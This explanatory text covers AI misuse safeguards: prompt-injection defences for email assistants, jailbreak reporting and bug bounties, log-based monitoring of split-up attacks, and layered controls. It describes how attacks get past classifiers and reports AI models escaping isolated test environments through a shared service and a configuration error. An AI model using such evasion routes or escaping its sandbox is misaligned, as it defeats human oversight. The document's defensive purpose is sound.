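The ban on sending has to cover every way information can leave the mailbox. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can pass information to a site's owner in the web address it requests. Removing the assistant's ability to send email therefore protects very little if its browser is unrestricted.

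An assistant that can't send anything is much less useful, so the developer could instead let it write only to people in the accountant's address book. Letting it reply only to people who wrote to it would not work, because the attacker is one of them. The developer could also limit what it reads. If it needs only this week's 200 messages and can read only those, a successful attack exposes at most 200 messages instead of 40,000.

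Another option is to have the model write drafts and the accountant press send. Human approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting files or writing to a new address. If the accountant has to approve a hundred actions a day, she will soon approve them without reading. Ordinary software should generate the approval screen and show the actual recipient and attachments, because a model that an attacker has manipulated may misdescribe the email.

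Isolation separates the part of the system that reads strangers' text from the part that can act. In 2023 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a version that uses two models. The model that reads incoming email has no tools. A second model has the tools, but it never sees the email's text and handles only a label, such as "summary 1", which ordinary software replaces with the real summary when showing it to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can then corrupt the summary but can't reach the model that sends mail. Willison warned that this design makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. It is poorly suited to an assistant that has to decide what to do based on an email's contents.

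Developers can also run an assistant's programs in a sandbox with no access to the rest of the computer. But a sandbox is software and can have flaws. For example, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

### Why a 99% filter is not enough

Willison argues that a classifier that catches 99% of malicious emails doesn't make it safe to leave the assistant's permissions unchanged, because 99% is a failing grade in application security. An attacker can keep trying until an email gets past the classifier, then reuse the same attack. Programmers wouldn't accept a 99% defence against SQL injection, where a complete one exists.

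No complete defence against prompt injection exists, so rejecting the filter doesn't give the developer a better one. What the developer can do is make success less valuable to the attacker. Suppose attackers send one malicious email to each of a firm's 1,000 employees, all of whom have an assistant that would obey it. A leaked mailbox costs the firm $50,000 and a false summary costs it $100. The total losses are then:

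| | Assistant can send email | Assistant cannot send email |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Filter that stops 99% | $500,000 | $1,000 |

The limit alone does better than the filter alone, though the firm would want both. The filter's result is also less dependable, because once an attacker finds a wording that always gets past the filter, the losses return to those in the row above. A model without permission to send can't send, however cleverly the attacker writes, provided that the software enforcing the limit works and the developer has not overlooked another route out.

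Willison recommends much the same thing. In 2025 he described a "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one. For an email assistant, the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove, because the assistant can do little without reading the user's mail and the messages other people send.

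### Open-weight models

Limits on tools work with any model, because the company that runs the assistant enforces them in its own software. But limits on users work only while the developer controls the machines that run the model, because once the weights are published, anyone can run it without an account, an identity check or a rate limit.

In August 2026, Z.ai considered its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Glasswing. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests, but once the weights were out, people who downloaded them could remove these protections.

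Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they were also reporting that their own company's lead had ended. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Within about five months of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, anyone with enough computing power could run a model nearly as good at this task.

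The length of such a head start depends on the subject and on how it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

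The gap in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, Lee and Barry of the research group Epoch AI ranked models on an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

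The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

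### What the delay is worth

Restricting a model delays attackers' access to its capabilities, but this only postpones attacks unless defenders use the time to repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 12,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers can repair 2,000 a month. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can choose from all 12,000. If only defenders have it for the first five months, 2,000 flaws are left when attackers get access. With a three-month head start, 6,000 are left.

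Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

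Restricting access to a model can't permanently keep its capabilities from attackers, because a developer can restrict only its own model. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it couldn't control what Z.ai trained or published, and Z.ai can't recall the weights it has published. Attackers who rely on open-weight models stay some months behind the best closed models, but they eventually get each capability.

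The harm from this is hard to see so far. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. A month is a short time, though, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any. Open-weight models also help defenders who don't qualify for the vetted programmes, or who, like Hugging Face in July, need help before anyone could review an application.

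A few months of lead time probably helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send users a repair within weeks of learning of a flaw, but there is no comparably quick way to protect a population against a new virus. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cybersecurity tasks. The model did not refuse any of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

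## Monitoring, reporting and repair

Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and some people who pass an identity check later misuse their access. A developer that keeps records can still find the misuse afterwards, close the accounts and fix the weakness that allowed it. The developer can't take back answers the user has already read, but a serious harmful project needs many answers, so a developer that notices after the tenth can still withhold the rest.

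### From the log to the ban

A log records each request and answer, along with the account and the time. It may also hold details that help link accounts, such as a payment card or network address. The log is too long for people to read, so automated systems search it. Unlike the classifiers that screen live traffic, these systems don't keep a user waiting, so they can use a large, slow model to read a whole conversation, or everything one account has asked in a month.

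People then investigate what these systems flag. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day and the automated review flags one in 2,000. Investigating those 5,000 daily flags at fifteen minutes each would take about 156 people working eight-hour days, so the developer has to group the flags by account and start with the worst. Most of the flags would probably be false alarms, so automatically banning every flagged account would save work but could shut a hospital or a security firm out of software it relies on. Investigators can also check facts outside the log, such as whether a research institute mentioned in a conversation exists.

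Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work. They get leads from Anthropic's detection tools and enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They establish what the user was doing and how, and try to identify the user if there is enough evidence. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. It also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

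*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used Anthropic's models to make tools for attacks, such as malware.

Banning a user takes the developer almost no effort, but the ban's effect depends on how hard it is for the user to open another account or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that they apparently meant to give to other companies' video models. OpenAI was increasingly finding people who used several models in this way.

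A banned attacker also learns that someone has noticed. Investigators who wait a few days before banning an account may find more of the accounts involved, but the model keeps helping the attacker in the meantime.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Some misuse is visible only when several requests are read together. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot for a polite letter about an overdue invoice. The next day he asks for the same letter in Portuguese, then for a spreadsheet to track who has replied, and a week later for an explanation of how international transfers work. Thousands of honest businesses make each of these requests every day, so nothing in any single request would justify a classifier blocking it, and a stricter threshold would mostly block honest businesses. Someone who reads all four requests and sees that the letters went out in the names of thirty companies has good reason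 to look further.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a similar example from computer security, given by Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the same user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the conversations may reveal an attack that neither would reveal alone.

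The attackers whose logs Talos analysed split up their projects in this way, and so did the group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This group gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told it that it was working for a security company. They targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

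Records also help the developer catch people who are still looking for a jailbreak. Some attackers automatically send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. A live classifier evaluates each variation separately and has to be right every time. In a log, several hundred nearly identical requests from one account are easy to spot, even if all of them failed.

All of this depends on having the parts in one place. If the swindler uses a different account for each request, the developer has to work out that the accounts are all his. If he uses three companies' chatbots, no company has all the parts. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer for the most revealing part, no developer has a record of that part.

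### Thirty days of records

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, Anthropic did not keep some business customers' requests and answers. Automated systems could screen each request as it arrived but could not compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this arrangement for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic or the cloud company that provides the model has by default kept all requests and answers for 30 days. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

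Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These rules reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. Thieves can steal stored conversations, which may also contain material that a business isn't free to share. Law firms hold their clients' secrets and drug companies hold reports on side effects, and many such businesses must follow rules on who may see the information, however trustworthy the reader is. A bank may have to notify its customers and change contracts before another company can store their data.

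According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the new rule also led some independent evaluators to withhold their private test questions from Fable 5. Their caution makes sense, since a test is less useful once its questions are shared, but it meant that outsiders knew less about the model.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, it wrote that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. That month, OpenAI began testing a different approach called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a business customer's requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text. The data stays on the customer's machines, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls.

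Two weeks later Anthropic announced a comparable system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company designed it with more than 100 businesses, including the largest American banks. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a password, and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

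The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each warning, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or answers. The monitoring also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database to finish a task.

Anthropic's system sends the warning to the customer, while OpenAI's sends it to the developer. If the customer is a bank and the problem is a rogue employee or a thief with an employee's password, the bank is the best recipient because it can question the employee and cancel the password the same day. But if the customer is a front company set up by criminals, a warning sent only to the customer lets the criminals know to be more careful. Anthropic's design therefore relies more on checking customers before they get access. OpenAI's signal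 reaches the developer in both cases, but without the text, the developer may find it hard to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

Anthropic also made a temporary exception that weakens its argument for monitoring. Its *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications until the new system is ready for them. The live classifiers still apply to these customers, Anthropic can withdraw the exception, and established companies are less likely than strangers to plan an attack. But Anthropic had cited the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for monitoring, and anyone who steals a login from one of these companies gets an account that nobody monitors over time.

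It is too early to say how much the records have helped. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers cases the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model without permission. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. The report therefore can't show how common misuse of each model was. It also can't include anything the monitoring missed.

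### The influence campaigns of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators targeted Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

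NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about what they had achieved. A request for help with a progress report looks harmless, and a classifier built to stop weapons advice would be unlikely to flag it. But the reports exposed the Russians by giving investigators what amounted to a description of the whole operation by the people running it.

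The campaign had already had effects by the time of the announcement. The operatives wrote that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. These events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that at least one took place. A Polish news site picked up the story in July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Some of the campaign's other falsehoods, which included fake leaked documents, spread widely enough to draw official denials.

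The Iranian campaign had run for longer. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest was from July 2025, about fifteen months before OpenAI announced the bans, though it may have noticed the accounts sooner. Banning the accounts did not remove the articles. The Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21, took down the invented authors' pages, but posts by one of them were still on Daily Kos, an American site, when NPR published its story.

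ChatGPT accounted for only part of this. Local researchers seem to have written much of the Russian centre's published material themselves, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the operation's work. The operatives also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Losing their accounts may have been little more than an inconvenience. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought the Iranians gained more from ChatGPT because it helped them write English that real editors accepted.

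OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators got around this by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. Monitoring still caught them, partly because they were indiscreet. A group that writes its own progress reports would leave investigators much less evidence, and published cases can't show how many such groups there are.

Computer intrusions can do damage before anyone reads a log. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September report in which attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic's report also includes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Banning an attacker's account doesn't stop them from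 using passwords they have already copied, so victims need to be told quickly enough to change them.

### From a reported jailbreak to a repair

Banning an account stops one user, but if that user had a jailbreak that works for anyone, the developer also has to repair the safeguards. Developers often learn of such jailbreaks from outsiders, so many companies run bug bounties. These have worked for ordinary software for decades, partly because the reward gives the finder an alternative to selling the flaw to criminals. Anthropic has made the same argument about jailbreaks.

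When a report arrives, the developer first tries to reproduce the jailbreak, which may take many attempts because a model's replies vary. The developer then decides how urgent the problem is, usually with a severity scale. A minor jailbreak can wait for the next scheduled update. For a severe one, the developer may want to lower a classifier's threshold the same day and accept the extra false positives until it has a more precise repair.

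Developers often repair a reported jailbreak by retraining a classifier on examples of it, variations of those examples, and harmless requests that look similar. They then test the new version on the reported technique and on ordinary traffic. They should also test it on older jailbreaks, because retraining can undo an earlier repair.

Most of these steps were public in the case of the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained its stricter classifier. It had announced the repair by 30 June, 18 days after the government acted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to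 Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

An outside retest is stronger evidence than the developer's own, because the developer wants the repair to have worked. But the new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique Amazon described. It doesn't measure how the classifier performs against someone who knows about the repair and changes the technique to avoid it.

Anthropic also said it would set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and begin temporary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Security researchers can now report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for many businesses.

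### Learning from one example

A single report helps a developer more if the repair also covers similar attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. They assumed a developer had seen only a few examples of each type of jailbreak. They used a language model to write many more in the same style, then trained several defences on the enlarged collection.

The most effective defense was an input classifier. Given one example of each type of attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that differed more from the examples, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 15. At those rates, an attack that originally worked 60% of the time would work less than 0.25% of the time if it was of a familiar type, and less than 4% of the time if it was altered.

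This work is old for the field, and it tested only one round of attack and defence, whereas real attackers look for a new method when one stops working. The defence also needs one example of each new type of jailbreak, so whoever finds one can use it until someone reports it or the developer's monitoring detects it. Still, the result suggests that a single report can be very valuable, and the Fable 5 repair is consistent with this. A system that discourages reports would therefore be harmful, since the developer loses protection against a whole family of attacks each time a researcher gives up.

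### Nowhere to report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that the present system does discourage reports. Both have found universal jailbreaks in leading models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Their work would be easier under the reforms they want, but the terms of most of the programmes they criticise are public and anyone can check them. They described these routes for reporting a jailbreak:

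| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons advice | Bug bounty | Admission to the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, for cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement, timing of publication agreed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, for weapons advice | Bug bounty | Admission to the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
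| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No promise of a reply or of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None, as its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used the email address to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

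Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from recording or reporting a model's dangers. Legal scholars have warned that a written record could later help victims prove negligence. Researchers have legal worries too, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks the developer's usage policy, and the promises that protect security researchers from being sued often don't clearly cover jailbreaks.

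Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers people to use the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that the work has to take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried the reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, but users get no acknowledgement and cannot track their reports. Another is a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither lets a researcher describe the method that produced a harmful answer.

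The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a poor reason to turn reports away. A company that can't repair a weakness this month can still search its logs for people using it, but only if it knows what to look for. Google has a point if "fixing" means making a model that resists jailbreaks in general. Nobody has managed that, and Google's researchers found that their classifiers do little against attackers who adapt.

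### Silence and self-grading

The two bug bounties for jailbreaks that elicit weapons advice restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Someone who reports a technique to one company may therefore be unable to tell the other, even if it works on both companies' models. Policymakers and the public can't find out how many serious jailbreaks there have been or how long the repairs took.

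Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice before the flaw is repaired would give it to the people who could do the most harm with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but point out that security researchers used to agree to a delay of a few months rather than permanent silence, and could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement just to tell a company about its flaws, especially when the company may not pay.

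One difference between jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws favours more secrecy. When Oracle repairs a buffer overflow, the published details are mostly useful against customers who haven't installed the patch. But a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on a dozen other models, including open-weight ones that nobody can patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal largely allows for this. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after the repair or an agreed delay. They could also inform governments and any other developer whose models were affected.

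They also complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A developer that announces that its model survived outside testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. A low grade may also mean a smaller reward or none, and the researcher can't appeal. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the main companies, but he reports that they dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Managers could overrule the expert, but the company would have to publish how often they did.

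These problems drive some researchers away. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, were largely critical. One was interested in the work but thought a non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. Other researchers publish their jailbreaks on X, where developers and criminals learn of them at the same time.

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme avoids most of these faults, since anyone can take part, tell other companies, and publish after coordinating the date. Anthropic set it up after the government intervened over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than any difference in risk, and they would like the same terms to apply to weapons advice. The case for using exactly the same terms is weaker for weapons advice,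 because a leaked jailbreak could do harm that no later repair would undo.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body modelled on CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon that published the 2002 advisory on Oracle's flaws. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, brought the affected companies together to repair them and published advisories afterwards.

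A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models may now have to file three reports under three sets of terms, if all three companies accept reports at all. With a clearing house, she would file one. The staff would check her identity, have specialists judge whether the answers were dangerous, and grade the jailbreak on a scale that all the companies helped write. They would then notify the three companies and the relevant governments at the same time and set a deadline for repairs. After the deadline, the researcher could publish only a general account, under her own name, and collect a reward from the companies. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

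CERT/CC's approach may be hard to copy for jailbreaks. When a software company ignores a report, CERT/CC can publish an advisory anyway, and customers can protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature. The people at risk from a jailbreak are mostly third parties who don't have that option. Publishing the details would put them in more danger, so the clearing house would have to rely on embarrassment or regulators to make a slow company act. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal it.

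In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems directly into CERT/CC's existing process. It gives researchers without contacts at the companies a way to report flaws. It doesn't oblige developers to respond, and the project is still at an early stage.

Developers also share some information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list from the industry's own safety body, includes the March 2025 announcement of an information-sharing agreement, a progress update from February 2026 and a brief from that May on reporting and responding to incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have joined the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to routinely share jailbreak data and repairs through it, and to publish how much they use it.

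## How the layers combine and why they can fail together

Developers combine these controls, and the mix they need changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out on 18 November 2026, describes one complete arrangement. It follows a model through three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outside users) and combines four layers:

| Layer | What it does | Failure it should catch |
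|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to behave as its developer intends, which includes refusing | A user asks for dangerous help, or a task tempts the model to break a rule |
| Isolation | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach | The model attempts something harmful despite its training |
| Blocking | Judges requests and actions, and stops dangerous ones | The model goes along with a harmful request |
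| Monitoring and response | Looks for unusual behaviour, investigates it and intervenes | Something has got past the other layers |

OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage of development, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research the model hasn't finished its safety training, so the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most capable models without an internet connection, behind several barriers. When staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI must rely more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

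Jailbreaks matter most after release, when some users deliberately try to make the model do harm. OpenAI adds tests by outsiders before release and investigations after it, in which AI agents and human reviewers gather evidence across several accounts. It also counts its vetting programmes as a layer, because they keep some capabilities away from most attackers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

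On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed, but the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

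Two and a half hours is a long time if a model is stealing passwords. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set a stricter rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI may not have classed the September alert as one of these. It now has a central switch, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the switch fails, the output of OpenAI's most capable research models stops too. If the switch let output through when it failed, a layer would be lost without anyone noticing.

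### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered defences comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in complex systems. In his Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes in it. A mistake that passes through a hole in one slice is usually stopped by the next, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The second layer then stops 90% of what the first missed, and the third stops 90% of what is left, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the attacks, or 0.1%.

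Now suppose that 5% of attacks pass every layer for a shared reason. Each layer still misses 10%, so tests of the separate layers give the same results as before. But the joint miss rate can't fall below 5%, which is fifty times the earlier figure. More layers hardly help:

| Number of layers | Attacks missed out of 10,000, independent failures | Attacks missed out of 10,000, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
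| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

(The last column assumes that the other 9,500 attacks get past each layer independently, at the rate that keeps each layer's total at 10%.)

With these figures, reducing the share of attacks that pass every layer for a common reason prevents far more misses than adding layers. Two layers would miss about 180 of the 10,000 attacks if that share were 1%, while a hundred layers would still miss 500 if it were 5%.

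A developer can measure how much the layers' failures overlap only by running the same attacks against every layer. If two layers each miss 10% of the attacks and both miss the same 1%, their failures look independent on that test. If both miss the same 5%, they share a weakness. The result holds only for the attacks in the test, because once somebody finds an attack that works, it may soon make up most of the attacks the system faces.

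### Where shared failures come from

One reason layers can fail together is that classifiers trained on the same examples have the same gaps. If a developer generates all its examples from one list of rules, as Anthropic did for its first classifiers, a danger missing from the list will probably be missing from every classifier's training data.

Layers can also share a base model, the general model from which a developer makes a more specialised one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) compared filters made from open-weight models. ShieldGemma, which Google built from Gemma 2 to detect harmful text, did best among the purpose-built filters, but Gemma 2 itself did better with only a prompt containing a few examples. A developer who installed both would be relying on a single base model, and text that Gemma 2 misinterprets might well get past both.

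Filters can also fail together because they read the same text. McKenzie and colleagues gave their output filter only the model's answer, so that wording in a request that fooled the input filter would not reach the output filter directly. This leaves the output filter without context. Anthropic instead built a classifier that reads the request and answer together, because some exchanges look harmful only as a whole, but this exposes the classifier to whatever the attacker wrote. McKenzie and colleagues expected real systems to include the combined kind as one component among several, which seems sensible.

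Refusal training, input classifiers and output classifiers usually apply to one conversation at a time, so a harmful project split into harmless parts across several conversations gets past all three, however accurate they are. Adding a fourth classifier with the same scope won't catch it either.

Layers that look separate on a diagram can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Both barriers failed through one internal service that supplied software components. The agents exchanged messages by leaving files on it, and they also used it to get online. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It says it designed the new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service isn't enough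 by itself.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. These defences should improve as the models do. But if a monitoring model has the same origins as the misbehaving model, they may have the same blind spots. OpenAI already uses teams of its own strongest models to test its isolation. These teams are probably better than people at finding the escapes that a similar model would try, but they are less suited to finding what all of OpenAI's models overlook.

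### Why different kinds of control help

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the purpose of stacking safeguards as "safety through redundancy". Redundancy works best against independent failures. A second engine helps an aeroplane when the first breaks down, but not when both run out of the fuel they share. Similarly, a second classifier built from the same base model and trained on the same data can correct some of the first one's random errors, but it will repeat many of the systematic ones.

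Controls that depend on different facts are less likely to fail together. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five types. Developers can filter the data from which a model first learns, train it further to refuse harmful requests, control who has access, monitor how people use it, and evaluate it before release to help decide the release conditions. The industry's own classification, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, is similar but adds a category for measures in the wider ecosystem.

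These types of control have different weaknesses. A jailbreak may get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but it can't make the model recall something it never learned. If the developer has left the most dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker who gets past every filter obtains less, though he may still find the material elsewhere and paste it in, or the model may look it up. An attacker who faces both a classifier and a passport check needs a separate trick for each, such as a cleverly worded prompt that may fool the classifier into missing a request for a weapon, and a stolen passport to get through the check.

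Different kinds of control can still depend on each other. Vetted customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme get fewer refusals on security work, so a thief who takes over a vetted account gets past access control and also faces fewer refusals. Monitoring may also be less effective, because a reviewer may think break-in tests from a security company's account are normal.

Adding layers also takes resources. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring of research models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A developer with a limited budget should ask what an extra layer would catch that the existing ones miss. A mediocre control with different weaknesses may be a better use of that budget than a second copy of an excellent one.

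### Prevention and detection together

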